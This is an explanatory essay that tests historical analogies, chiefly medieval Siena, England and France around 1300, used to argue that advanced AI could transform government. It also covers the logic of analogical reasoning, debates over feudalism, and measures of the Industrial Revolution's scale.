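# Historical analogies for anticipating transformative change in governance and society

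## What comparisons with past societies are meant to show

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past case resembles a present or future one in some respects, it also resembles it in another. People have used such arguments about governments since antiquity. HistoryExtra's *Does history really repeat itself?* (2026) gives the example of Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, who thought that states cycle through six stages from monarchy to mob rule. Writers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform society now use historical analogies too. Some compare AI with a past technology, such as the printing press or the atomic bomb. Others compare whole societies. They argue that because medieval Europeans lived under governments very unlike modern ones, people a few decades from now might live under governments very unlike today's.

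Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, compares whole societies in her essay "Good government". She starts from the frescoes that Ambrogio Lorenzetti painted in 1338 and 1339 in the room of Siena's town hall where the city's magistrates held council. One wall shows the effects of good government, with crops ready to harvest, a farmer driving his pig to town and citizens dancing at a wedding. The opposite wall shows the effects of bad government, and a third fresco between them shows the virtues that governing well requires. Hadshar wants people to imagine in similar detail what good government would look like once AI is extremely powerful. She spends only a few lines on the comparison with the past before turning to her own list of virtues for such a government, which takes up most of the essay.

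In those lines she makes four claims, about possibility, direction, timing and size. The first is that nation states are "a historical rather than a natural phenomenon", so they could change or disappear. The second is that every government so far has needed the cooperation of at least some of the people it governs, and AI could remove that need. The third is that the coming shift will be "a lot faster" than the move from religious to secular government or from city states to nations. The fourth is that it will "probably be more profound".

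Hadshar argues that transformative change in governance is possible and gives reasons for the direction it might take, but she only asserts its timing and size. Her example of possibility is Siena, whose magistrates governed a city state several centuries before secular, bureaucratic government existed in its full form. Her argument about direction is that even an oppressive ruler relies on bureaucrats and loyalists to get things done, and any ruler has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and fed, since healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Fully automated government would weaken both constraints, though Hadshar says it is unclear what would happen then. She covers timing and size in a single sentence, which hedges the size with "probably" but doesn't hedge the speed. A reader could use the direction claim to partly support the size claim, though Hadshar doesn't, because losing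 a condition common to all past governments sounds like a bigger change than swapping one kind of government for another. She introduces her picture of future government as "musings only", not as a forecast. The four claims are still worth testing separately, since someone can accept one and reject the other three.

Historians usually date the end of the Sienese Republic to 1555, not to 1399 as Hadshar does. Hadshar's date, and the count of 37 raids on the city by mercenary armies before then, match the library summary of Caferro's *Mercenary companies and the decline of Siena* (1998). Siena did surrender its independence in 1399, according to a review of the book in De Re Militari, which describes the city as a satellite of the Visconti, the ruling family of Milan, well before that. But the republic was later restored. Savelli's *Aprile 1555* recounts that its government signed its surrender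 to Cosimo de' Medici, Duke of Florence, on 17 April 1555, that Philip II of Spain ceded the city to him in 1557, and that a republic in exile held out at Montalcino until 1559.

The choice of end date matters to the argument, because one date implies that Siena's form of government survived for 60 years after the frescoes and the other implies 216. Siena's history also complicates the step from city states to nation states, because Cosimo received the city as a fief and it belonged to a dynastic state for the next three centuries. Some things hardly changed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the building with the frescoes has been in continuous use as the city hall since Lorenzetti's day.

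### Governance and transformative AI

Governance here means how a society makes and enforces collective decisions, whether through states, churches, cities, firms or other bodies. GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI, uses the word about as broadly, including norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as the actions of states. If governance were only what nation states do, fourteenth-century Siena would have had none, and the change since then would be total by definition. Under the broad definition, Siena had plenty of governance, and we can ask which parts of it changed.

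In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four existing definitions of "transformative AI" and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. The best known, Holden Karnofsky's from 2016, covers AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, but doesn't specify what makes a change radical.

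Their own proposal starts from practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources, once it has happened. Such changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). This gives three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
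- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The historical analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Writers on AI who compare the future with the Middle Ages generally have something like the radical level in mind. From here on, "transformative AI" without a qualifier will mean that level, in line with Karnofsky's definition. The scale doesn't fit claims about government very neatly, because all its examples are technologies or revolutions in production, and the long-run measures that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot are economic output and the capacity to make war. A change in who rules, and by what right, might barely show up in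 either measure. The clause about reversing trends is more useful here, since the spread of the nation state looks like a trend of that kind. But "more profound than the rise of nation states" and "comparable to the industrial revolution" are different thresholds, and a change could pass only one of them.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. A source $S$ is similar to a target $T$ in certain known respects; $S$ has some further feature $Q$; therefore $T$ has $Q$ too, or something like it. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and how much support it gets depends on what the similarities and differences are. The philosopher Mary Hesse, developing terms from John Maynard Keynes, sorted them into a positive analogy (known similarities), a negative analogy (known differences)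 and a neutral analogy (features of the source that the target may or may not share). The inferred feature comes out of the neutral analogy. Hadshar's comparison might look like this in Hesse's terms:

| | Siena in 1338 (source) | Nation states facing advanced AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Its government arose at a particular time and from particular circumstances | So did theirs |
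| Negative analogy | Only people could do the work of governing; stronger neighbours could conquer the city | Machines might do that work; the largest states have no stronger neighbour |
| Neutral analogy | Secular and bureaucratic government developed over centuries | Unknown |
| Inferred feature | A different form of government replaced it | A different form may replace them |

Counting the rows for and against an analogy doesn't show how strong it is, because an extra similarity can weaken the argument. The encyclopedia gives an example. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars was more likely to have life, because cold is bad for life.

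The strength of an analogy depends on how the similarities bear on the conclusion. Hesse therefore required a causal connection, in the source, between the shared features and the inferred one, and she rejected analogies in which an essential part of that connection is known to fail in the target. Her rule is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electrical fluid of the laboratory and correctly guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking those properties to this one. Paul Bartha later relaxed the rule but still required a clear connection in the source, which may be causal, functional or even a mathematical proof. He also required reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means at least that no critical difference rules it out.

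A British example shows how much this requirement can filter out. In early 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government faced mass opposition to its Community Charge, known as the poll tax. That March, the *Kentish Gazette* announced "Re-enacting 1381 revolt" ahead of a three-day protest march to London. The 1381 revolt was partly a response to poll taxes, and both episodes brought violence to the capital. According to HistoryExtra, the implied lesson was that neither the English of 1381 nor the British of 1990 would stand for an unfair tax.

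Much of this resemblance is superficial. The shared name was a nickname in the modern case. The march on London may not be an independent similarity either, since the word "re-enacting" suggests that the protesters had 1381 in mind and were copying it. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related are alike, and by that definition the name and the route matter little. A relation that might matter is the one between a charge per head, which ignores ability to pay, and the anger of people who can't easily pay it. If that connection held in both years, the comparison supports a modest conclusion about taxes per head, but not the idea that the English have never put up with an unfair tax. The protesters of 1990 could also vote against the government, unlike the rebels of 1381, and this difference is close to the causes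 of the unrest.

Hadshar's own argument creates a similar problem near the causal centre of her comparison. If every past government needed human cooperation, then every past change of government, including Siena's, happened under that condition. On her account, advanced AI might remove it. By Hesse's standard, that would be a difference in an essential cause, and by Bartha's it would be at least potentially a critical difference. So the stronger the direction argument is, the less we can infer from Siena about what comes next. The possibility claim survives because it needs so little support.

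### What evidence each claim needs

One form of government that ended is enough to show that forms of government are not permanent. City states existed and later lost their independence, so political order is not fixed by nature, and we don't need a theory of why they lost it to conclude this. A critic could fairly call this a weak claim, because one case can't establish how likely nation states are to end. They might be more durable than the cities they absorbed, and the row of the table about stronger neighbours could be used to support that view.

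According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. Historical comparisons can show the second far more easily. Iskander Rehman makes a similar point in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*. He compares AI to the printing press, the combustion engine and nuclear weapons, grants that one could quibble with every analogy, and concludes that good analogies open up possibilities but shouldn't dictate probabilities. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* makes a related distinction between predictive and conceptual uses of analogy. Hadshar's use of Lorenzetti's frescoes is mainly conceptual, since she borrows their form for her own list of virtues, which requires no claim about what will happen.

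Calling a future change "more profound" than a past one is a claim about size, so it requires saying what is being measured, measuring the past change, and estimating the future one on the same scale. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, gets further with this than Hadshar does, and it also goes back to the fourteenth century. Its test for AI is whether the deep structures of ordinary life change within a single lifetime. Its two clear examples are England after the Black Death and the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It draws three signs of such change from them: a basic assumption about society reverses, people's use of time changes, and the state takes on a different purpose. In England, the plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of the population. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to freeze wages and keep workers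 in their places, but it failed, and labour, which people had thought of as tied to the land, became something a person could sell.

Hadshar finds no structural transformation from AI so far by these three signs, though she thinks one is possible. Her essay mentions events of spring 2025, so her conclusion may already be out of date. One strength of her method is that another reader can apply the same signs later and disagree. Its weakness is that she took the signs from two cases she picked because they were dramatic, and a different pair might have yielded a different list. She also mentions the Black Death in a postscript on Siena, where about half the population died, but she uses it to show how much people stand to lose, not to measure political change.

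Some comparisons are meant to show the direction of an effect, in this case whether rulers who need people less treat them worse or share less power with them. One city's history can't settle this. Between 1338 and 1555 Siena went through plague, mercenary raids, forced loans and debts, foreign domination and a siege, and any of these might explain a given change in its government. Separating them would take many cases in which rulers depended on their subjects to different degrees, along with some account of how the dependence worked. Even a strong result would come from rulers who needed fewer people, which is still some way from a government that needs none, and no past case of such a government exists.

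The medieval comparison may help least with timing. When Hadshar says that the coming shift will be faster than the one from city states to nations, the past serves as a baseline, and the evidence for "faster" has to come from elsewhere. The speed of past change is also unclear. The R Street Institute essay presents the aftermath of the Black Death as change within a lifetime, but it also says that the plague set off a decline of aristocratic rule that took centuries. Both may be true, since labour markets and governments can change at different speeds, so the pace depends on which of the two a writer has in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might transform society as electricity did, but in much less time, because it works through information technology that already exists. That is a reason to expect the technology to spread quickly, but judging whether courts, parliaments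 and tax offices would change at the same rate requires evidence about what slowed institutions down in the past and whether AI would remove it.

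## How medieval European government differed from government today

To judge whether a future change in government would be larger than past ones, we first need to know how large a past one was. The medieval period in Europe lasted about a thousand years, so a writer who picks freely from it can find almost any contrast with the present. It is safer to choose a date, a few places and a list of features before comparing.

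Three governments from around 1300 can be compared with their present-day counterparts: England under Edward I, France under Philip IV, and Siena, the city whose frescoes Hadshar started from. Siena was run by a committee known as the Nine. Bowsky, in *The Impact of the Black Death*, calls it a mercantile-banking oligarchy and dates its rule from 1287 to 1355, while Hook, in *The Rule of the Nine in Siena*, has it seizing power in 1285. The obvious counterparts of England and France are the United Kingdom and the French Republic, but Siena has two, the present-day municipality and the Italian Republic. The municipality can't wage war or execute anyone, so next to it the commune of 1300 looks like a government that lost most of its powers. Next to the Italian Republic, the commune looks like a very small government that a much bigger one replaced. The Republic is the better match because it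 now does the things that made Siena a government in its own right.

How much medieval government differed from government today also depends on the date chosen for comparison. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a summary of work by Joseph Strayer and Brian Downing, Europe had nothing that could count as a state between the fall of Rome and about 1100, because people owed loyalty to a lord in person and not to an abstract body that would outlive him. States emerged in England and France between 1100 and 1300, and later elsewhere. The difference from today is therefore larger for the year 1000 than for 1300. It is smaller still for 1480, since Scales, in *The Latin West*, finds that the political institutions that lasted into modern times were in place by the later fifteenth century.

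| | Around 1300 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Control of territory | Lords, cities and churches with overlapping authority | One state with final authority inside a border |
| Courts | Royal, church, merchant and manorial | One state system, plus some treaty courts |
| Taxation | Occasional direct taxes, customs, royal estates | Permanent taxes on most incomes and purchases |
| Armed force | Kings, nobles, cities and some families | The state, with few exceptions |
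| Officials | Clergy, local notables, private tax collectors | Salaried public employees |
| The Church's authority | Taxed, judged, and helped make and unmake rulers | One organisation among many under state law |
| Basis of legitimacy | God, inheritance, custom, personal oaths | Elections and constitutions |
| Who was consulted | Nobles, clergy, leading townsmen | Nearly all adult citizens, at intervals |
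| Legal status of persons | Varied with birth and occupation | Formally equal among citizens |

### Territory, courts and armed force

In most of Europe around 1300, nobody had the final authority that modern states claim over everyone in their territory. In *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty*, Salter and Young (2023) point out that each lord governed his lands, but the lord above him also had authority over them. They imagine two nobles, A and B, both vassals of a greater lord, meaning that they have promised him service in return for protection. If A raids B's lands, B has to defend the people who live there, and the greater lord has to settle the quarrel because both men are his vassals. In England today, the same raid would simply be a crime, and A and B would have no official part in dealing with it.

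Authority was also divided within small areas. In 1306, fifty-one local authorities shared the cost of maintaining about thirty kilometres of the main road through Siena's territory towards Rome. Kings faced divided authority on a larger scale. *Benchmarking medieval economic development* (2016) describes how, in the 1290s, the Welsh revolted against Edward I, and the Scots rejected his demands for men and taxes and allied with France. In Broadstreet's *Tilly Goes to Church*, Anna Grzymala-Busse cites a rough count of as many as 500 independent states in Europe in 1500 and 30 four centuries later.

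In medieval England, royal, church and merchant courts had overlapping jurisdictions, and they had a reason to attract business because they earned fees from the people who used them. Modern courts mostly don't compete like this, but authority still overlaps. Salter and Young compare the medieval arrangement to American federalism, in which a person lives under local, state and federal government at once. The main difference is that the American governments divide their powers under one written constitution, whereas medieval authorities had often acquired theirs separately, by grant, custom or force, and had to defend them.

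The government of medieval Siena regulated private warfare more strictly over time, but it still treated armed families as a normal part of city life. The leading families lived in fortified houses with high towers, which they used as refuges and for throwing things at their enemies. An eighteenth-century antiquary counted 56 such towers from older documents. The city's statutes of 1262 fined the main owner of a tower or fortified palace 100 lire if anyone threw something from it to cause injury or "to begin or carry on warfare". The fine for an ordinary house was 25 lire. By the early fourteenth century, the owner of a tower faced a fine of 400 lire, and the thrower could lose a hand if he didn't pay his own fine within a month. In an emergency, the commune could take over and garrison the towers it needed.

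### Money and officials

English kings had long lived mainly off their own estates and rights. Moore (2023), in *The "Resource Curse" of Medieval English State Finance, c.1155-1453*, describes how historians see the later Middle Ages as a transition from this "demesne state" to a "tax state", with competition against France driving up taxation. The transition was under way around 1300. England had customs duties from 1275, and in 1290 Edward I levied a tax on movable goods that raised more than any later medieval tax.

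Historians usually put the yield of that tax at a little under £120,000 and English national income at the time at £4 million to £5 million, so the tax took perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of national income. The king collected it on top of his income from customs and estates, but he couldn't count on such a tax every year. Taxes now take more than a third of national income in Britain and over two fifths in France.

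The medieval percentage is only a rough guide because national output for this period is a reconstruction, as Broadberry (2024) explains in *The Size of the Medieval Economy*. The farming figures rely heavily on manor accounts, which are biased towards big church estates in the south and east. Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that England had 12.75 million acres of arable land in 1290. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks this is too low, and Broadberry replies that Clark's figure would require over 4 million acres more than English farmers ploughed in 1871. If Clark were right, output would have been larger and the king's share even smaller, but on either view the medieval share was far below the modern one.

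Much of this gap opened long after the Middle Ages ended. According to *Great Revenue Divergence*, Western states greatly improved their ability to raise revenue in the century after the late 1700s, when they collected large amounts of information about their populations, introduced income taxes and industrialised. The difference between 1300 and today therefore includes the effects of the railway age and the world wars, and can't all be attributed to the end of medieval government.

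Officials are harder to compare than taxes, because it's unclear whom to count as one. Bishops served English and French kings as chancellors, judges and diplomats but drew their income from the Church. Sheriffs collected royal revenue in the English counties. In Siena, private contractors advanced money to the city and recovered it by collecting the indirect taxes, so they petitioned the commune for relief when war interrupted the market. Britain's public sector now employs about six million people, more than the entire population of England in 1290, which the economic historian Bruce Campbell puts at between 4 and 4½ million. Because Britain now has far more people, the proportion, about one resident in eleven, is a fairer measure. Many of these employees are nurses and teachers, whose medieval equivalents, where there were any, mostly worked for the Church.

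Paperwork is a more direct sign of how much administration there was. Moore counts the surviving sheets of parchment in the main series of English royal records and finds 16 for 1130, 118 for 1200 and 502 for 1300. More than half the sheets from 1300 come from the courts. The count probably exaggerates the growth of government, because later documents had a better chance of surviving. Moore also warns that hoarding records isn't evidence of efficiency. The count also makes England look unusual. Fires in 1618 and 1737 destroyed the judicial records of the French parlement and the financial records of the chamber of accounts, so nobody can make the same count for Philip IV.

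Despite keeping so many written records, Edward's government had a poor understanding of its own finances. The Exchequer existed mainly to check that royal officials weren't cheating the king. Its annual accounts were little help in working out total income and spending, though officials could draw up a budget when they needed one. From the middle of the thirteenth century, the king could also order payments out of revenue that had not yet arrived, which let him overspend without knowing by how much. Modern finance ministries may also overspend, but they publish figures showing the amount.

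### The Church, legitimacy and the status of persons

The Church provides the sharpest contrast with government today. Grzymala-Busse estimates that it held 25 to 40 per cent of the land in Europe. It taxed both clergy and laity, and its courts applied its own law. The pope could put a whole country under interdict. He could also excommunicate a king, which cut the king off from the sacraments and, people believed, from salvation. Scales adds that oaths held political society together at every level, and that only the Church could release people from them. An excommunicated king therefore also faced the risk that his subjects might stop regarding their oaths to him as binding.

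By 1300 kings were already resisting papal authority. Pope Boniface VIII tried to stop Philip IV from taxing the French clergy without papal consent, but Philip did not wait for permission, and in 1303 his agents seized the pope at Anagni. No modern European government needs a church's permission to tax. The change in the church's power over kings and governments is larger when measured from a century earlier, when the papacy was at its height, than from 1303.

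A medieval ruler's right to rule usually rested on several things. Salter and Young list homage, fealty, wealth, military might and the will of God. Inheritance also mattered, at least for kings. Siena had no king, so its leading officials were selected and swore an oath that included a promise to govern the highway "to the honour of God". Governments today claim authority from voters and a constitution. Some older forms survive, such as an archbishop crowning the British monarch, but few people in Britain would accept that ceremony as a reason to obey a prime minister who had lost an election.

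Governments now consult many more people than medieval rulers did, but in some ways less deeply. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, distinguishes "early democracy", in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly, from modern democracy, in which all adults can vote for representatives. People with a place in an early democracy took part often and directly, whereas a modern citizen's formal role is mostly limited to voting. Stasavage found early democracy in many parts of the world, not only medieval Europe. Around 1300, an English baron or a merchant on one of Siena's councils had more say in government than most British or Italian citizens do now, though a peasant had far less.

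Medieval law also gave people different rights depending on their status. An unfree English peasant, or villein, had fewer rights than a free man and had to work on his lord's land as well as his own. Clergy could have their cases heard in church courts. High birth didn't always help. Siena drew up a list of 53 magnate families in 1277, and the Nine, who later governed the city, barred such families from their office. Modern states formally treat their citizens as equals before the law, but birth still usually determines a person's citizenship, and therefore where they may live, work and vote.

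### What lasted

Several institutions now associated with modern government were working by 1300. Kings summoned assemblies and asked them to agree to taxes. Grzymala-Busse traces the ideas behind this practice to Roman law as church lawyers reinterpreted it. One was that what touches all must be approved by all. Another was that representatives should have full power to bind the people who sent them, so that those people couldn't later disown the decision. Church lawyers also worked out a version of majority rule. She dates the golden age of medieval parliaments to between 1250 and 1450, well before the expensive wars that many scholars have used to explain them.

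These assemblies were more continuous in some countries than in others. The English parliament has a fairly unbroken history from Edward I's time to the present, although its powers and its voters have changed almost completely. In France, the Estates General grew out of meetings like the one in 1302, when Philip IV summoned representatives of the clergy, the nobility and the towns. In 1636, when a French missionary compared a council of the Huron people in North America to the Estates General, the Estates had not met for over twenty years and, as Stasavage notes, would not meet again until 1789. A French historian could reasonably call taxation by consent a medieval idea that lapsed and came back.

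Written law has an equally long history. Scholars rediscovered Roman law in the 1070s and systematized Church law in the 1140s, and the demand for trained lawyers then helped universities to flourish. Trial by ordeal, in which a court might look for God's verdict in how a burn healed, died out after the Church's council of 1215 forbade clergy to take part. A few clauses of Magna Carta, in the version that Edward I confirmed in 1297, are still law in England. One protects free men from imprisonment without lawful judgment, and another confirms the liberties of the City of London, which still has its own corporation and Lord Mayor.

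Popes and kings competed to charter universities, and some of those universities are still teaching. The University of Siena, which dates its founding to 1240, has outlasted the Sienese republic, the dukes of Florence and the kingdom of Italy. Someone in 1300 trying to guess which of the city's institutions would survive for seven centuries might not have thought the university more likely to last than the commune.

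Moore stresses, however, that departments of the English government kept their names while their functions changed fundamentally. In the twelfth century most royal money passed physically through the treasury, but after about 1250 the wardrobe, originally part of the king's household, became the main spending department. Britain's finance minister is still called the Chancellor of the Exchequer, but does a job that nobody in the Exchequer did in 1300. A function that people have kept performing in a recognisable way, such as bargaining over taxes in an assembly, is more useful evidence of continuity than a name.

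### The trouble with "feudalism"

Much of what people think they know about medieval government comes from writers who despised the period. The Italian humanist Petrarch, who died in 1374, believed he was living at the end of a dark age that would finish when people recovered the learning of antiquity. Later humanists adopted this scheme, which gave us the name "Middle Ages" for the period between antiquity and its revival. Enlightenment writers were just as contemptuous, and in the nineteenth century Karl Marx wrote of the French Revolution sweeping away "medieval rubbish". Historians gave up the idea of the Dark Ages long ago, but people still use "medieval" as an insult. When somebody uses the Middle Ages to suggest how strange the future might be, some of the strangeness comes from this tradition rather than from the evidence.

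The word "feudalism" causes a related problem, because it implies that the whole period had a single system. The historian Elizabeth A. R. Brown attacked the word in her 1974 article "The Tyranny of a Construct". She pointed out that scholars defined it in incompatible ways. Some meant only the ties of land and service among warriors, while others meant an entire society, including peasants. Many admitted that the term was misleading but kept teaching it as a convenient simplification. Brown thought this did damage, because historians who had a model of feudal society in mind ranked actual places by how closely they matched it and treated whatever didn't fit as an exception. She wanted historians to drop the word and describe what people in particular places did.

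Susan Reynolds went further in her 1994 book *Fiefs and Vassals*. In the usual account, lords granted land, called fiefs, to vassals in return for military service, and these grants held society together when governments were weak. Reynolds argued from the documents that this account owes more to lawyers than to early medieval practice. Nobles in the earlier period mostly held their land as something close to full property. Clear rules about fiefs came from the twelfth century on, when professional lawyers were writing about them and rulers had the clerks and courts to enforce obligations. If she is right, the features that textbooks attribute to weak government were largely the work of governments that were getting stronger.

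Her argument is relevant to 1300, which falls well inside the period of lawyers and clerks. It also contradicts a common account in which states replaced feudalism in Europe, since Edward I's judges were defining the rules of landholding and building up a state at the same time.

In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024* (2024), a post on his blog, the historian Bret Devereaux separates three things grouped together as feudalism: a political system based on vassals, an economic system in which landholders run large estates with dependent labour, and serfdom, a legal status that ties people to the land. They coincided for a few centuries in parts of Europe, but none of them requires the others. Estates with dependent farmers existed in many societies that had no vassals, and in many places they outlived serfdom. Some of Europe was never feudal even by the traditional definition, including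 the Italian communes, one of the three governments in this comparison.

Devereaux was answering a social media post that praised feudalism for a thousand years of stability. He replied that the political system didn't take shape until the ninth and tenth centuries, when offices that kings had once appointed people to became hereditary, and that it was no longer a way of raising armies by 1500. The stability is an illusion that comes from using one name for many different arrangements. Distant centuries also seem calmer because readers know less about them. A short history of France, for example, will mention Charlemagne and the Hundred Years' War but leave out most of the wars in between.

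His example is a peasant living outside the castle at Mouzeuil, in western France, in the early eleventh century. Within about two decades the castle passed from one lord to another at least four times, more than once during a war. For the peasant the local lord was the government, so he lived through at least four changes of regime, probably with soldiers taking his crops each time. None of this would appear in a summary of the period. Siena's government can also look more stable than it was, because a writer who knows the city from the frescoes sees it under the Nine, during an unusually good period. Hook describes the city as proverbially ungovernable, with regimes that rose and fell at ever shorter intervals, and the Nine as the recognised exception.

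This illusion affects any comparison between "feudal Europe" and "the nation state". If "feudal Europe" is taken to mean five or more centuries in which little happened, the rise of nation states looks like a single jump from one fixed arrangement to another. But if governments were changing throughout, the jump was really many smaller changes, most of which people at the time would not have recognised as the end of an era. The total difference between 1300 and today is the same either way, but it is a weaker precedent for one large transformation if it built up gradually.

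Historians still disagree about seemingly basic details. Salter and Young write that villeins did homage to nobles and became their vassals. Devereaux says that peasants were not vassals and took no oaths of homage or fealty, and he considers the familiar pyramid diagram, with the king at the top and peasants at the bottom, plainly wrong. Both accounts agree that villeins were unfree and owed labour, so the comparison of legal status above doesn't depend on which is right. That is a good reason to compare particular features and avoid the word "feudalism".

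### Whether divided authority governed well

The economists Salter and Young think medieval government deserves a better reputation than the humanists gave it. They define good governance as government that protects people's property under the rule of law and takes wealth from them only to provide things that benefit everyone. A road network that all citizens use might qualify, but a subsidy to farmers would not, because it takes from some people to give to others.

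Their argument starts from what they call political property rights, which are rights to govern that someone holds much as they might hold land, such as a lord's right to run a court. They argue that the medieval lords, bishops and, later, city governments that held such rights also had an economic stake in the places they governed. These rulers grew richer when their people did and learned from their income whether they were governing well. Many were also strong enough to defend their rights without help, so a king could not simply take the rights away. He had to bargain, and people with something to lose accept a bargain only if it leaves them better off. Over centuries, in their view, many such bargains produced government that served general interests. Their best-known example is Magna Carta, in which King John made concessions to his barons in 1215. They call the whole arrangement "polycentric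 sovereignty" and expect it to do better than either autocracy or democracy.

This is a fairly convincing reply to the idea that medieval Europe was simply chaotic. A system with many centres of power can still have rules, and people in it can know which court to go to. Competition among the courts is also a plausible reason why some of them might have judged fairly.

The larger claim has a serious weakness, because a bargain protects only the people who take part in it, and villeins took no part. The great tax of 1290 is an uncomfortable example. It looks like exactly the kind of exchange that Salter and Young have in mind, since Edward I needed money and obtained consent from people strong enough to refuse. In the same summer he expelled England's Jews, a minority that couldn't bargain, and historians have linked the two events, treating the expulsion as part of what he gave in return for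 consent.

War is another difficulty for the claim that medieval lords had good incentives. A lord who expects to keep a village has a reason to help it prosper, but the lords around Mouzeuil couldn't expect to keep theirs for long, and each had a reason to strip his rival's lands. Anyone strong enough to defend their own rights also tends to be strong enough to attack someone else's. Salter and Young acknowledge a version of this problem in federal systems, where a central government that can discipline the members can also prey on them. They think that armed independence at every level kept the problem in check, and it may have done so for the powerful. Devereaux does say that small wars were less destructive than later ones because governments could do so much less, but this doesn't show that lords had good incentives.

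The economic evidence can't settle the matter. Salter and Young say that they assume, rather than try to prove, a connection between liberty and wealth. They also expect the benefits of medieval institutions to have arrived after long delays, and they say that strong early modern states suppressed parts of the medieval system in the meantime. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this theory, since growth in 1250 would have supported it, and growth five hundred years later under quite different governments supports it too.

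They anticipate the charge of writing "Whig history", historian Herbert Butterfield's term for histories that treat the past as progress towards the present. They admit that they study the past because of what it led to, and that they approve of the result, but they deny telling a story of heroes who fought for freedom. In their account, King John's barons pursued their own interests, and liberty was an unintended consequence. This clears them of moralising, but they still risk starting from an outcome and finding only the causes that lead to it. They also say that they are not trained historians and relied on other people's accounts of the sources. That is a fair warning, since Reynolds rejected much of the older literature on lords and vassals.

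European governments in 1300 worked, after a fashion, on principles that most of us would not think of as government. The arrangements that came later replaced an existing order rather than creating order where there had been none.

### How far the comparison goes

England, France and Siena show that a form of government can disappear even when almost everyone living under it takes it for granted. Few people in 1300 could have pictured a state that ignored the pope, gave villeins' descendants the vote and spent two fifths of what the country produced. The three cases support this claim slightly better than Siena would alone.

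The size of the change since medieval times has to be judged feature by feature. The tax share grew by a factor of ten or more, and the Church lost nearly all its power over rulers. The right to be consulted spread from a small minority to nearly every adult citizen. Assemblies and universities changed much less in form, though they now admit a much wider range of people. There is no obvious way to combine these changes into one total, because nobody has agreed on how to weigh, for example, a rise in taxes against the abolition of villeinage. A future change could easily be larger than this one in some respects and smaller in others.

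The list is weighted towards what modern states do. They have plenty of tax revenue and salaried officials, so a comparison based on these will show growth. A bishop in 1300 would have put the care of souls near the top of his list, and by that measure he might have concluded that governments today do very little governing.

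## Measuring how much a society has changed

The claim that government will soon differ from ours as much as ours differs from medieval government compares two amounts of change, so it is neither true nor false until someone supplies a unit for measuring them. A few researchers have developed such units for whole societies. Government is only a small part of what they measured, but their work illustrates what measuring social change involves.

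### Six measures of well-being

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, tried to measure the impact of the Industrial Revolution, which many economic historians consider the most transformative event since the invention of farming. He started from a list of things that make human lives go well, including health, wealth, freedom, happiness and good relationships. He then looked for measures of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and settled on six.

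| Measure | What it stands for | Values before industrialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years |
| Output (GDP) per person | Economic well-being | 90 to 200 dollars a year, in 1990 prices |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Nearly everyone |
| Energy captured per person | Power to get things done | Estimates for the leading regions of West and East |
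| War-making capacity | Power that comes from technology | Estimates for the same regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Zero |

Life expectancy combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents in one number. Muehlhauser included extreme poverty alongside average output because extra money does more for someone living on two dollars a day than for someone comfortable. He used war-making capacity as a sign of how much technology lets people do, since a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods there. Historians have also recorded wars in great detail, so the evidence is unusually good.

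When Muehlhauser plotted the six measures on one chart, all six turned sharply upwards shortly after 1800. World output per person, which had stayed under about 200 dollars since antiquity, reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years before industrialisation, and it rose by about 36 years afterwards. He found no other rise or fall of similar size in recorded history. He estimated that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population, yet it had no lasting effect on the curves. The R Street Institute essay counted England after the same plague as one of its two clear cases of transformation. They can both be right, since the essay was about work and the state in one country and Muehlhauser mostly looked at world averages.

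The chart makes the break look more uniform than it was. Each line has its own vertical axis, so life expectancy, which roughly doubled, seems to climb as far as output per person, which grew more than thirtyfold. The lines are also flat before 1800 partly because Muehlhauser had no proper global figures for life expectancy or poverty in ancient and medieval times, so he drew gentle slopes to represent what historians generally believe. He is open about this, and better data would be very unlikely to raise the estimate of medieval life expectancy from 30 to 60. But the six curves aren't independent evidence of a break, because richer societies also tend to use more energy, build better weapons and keep people alive for longer.

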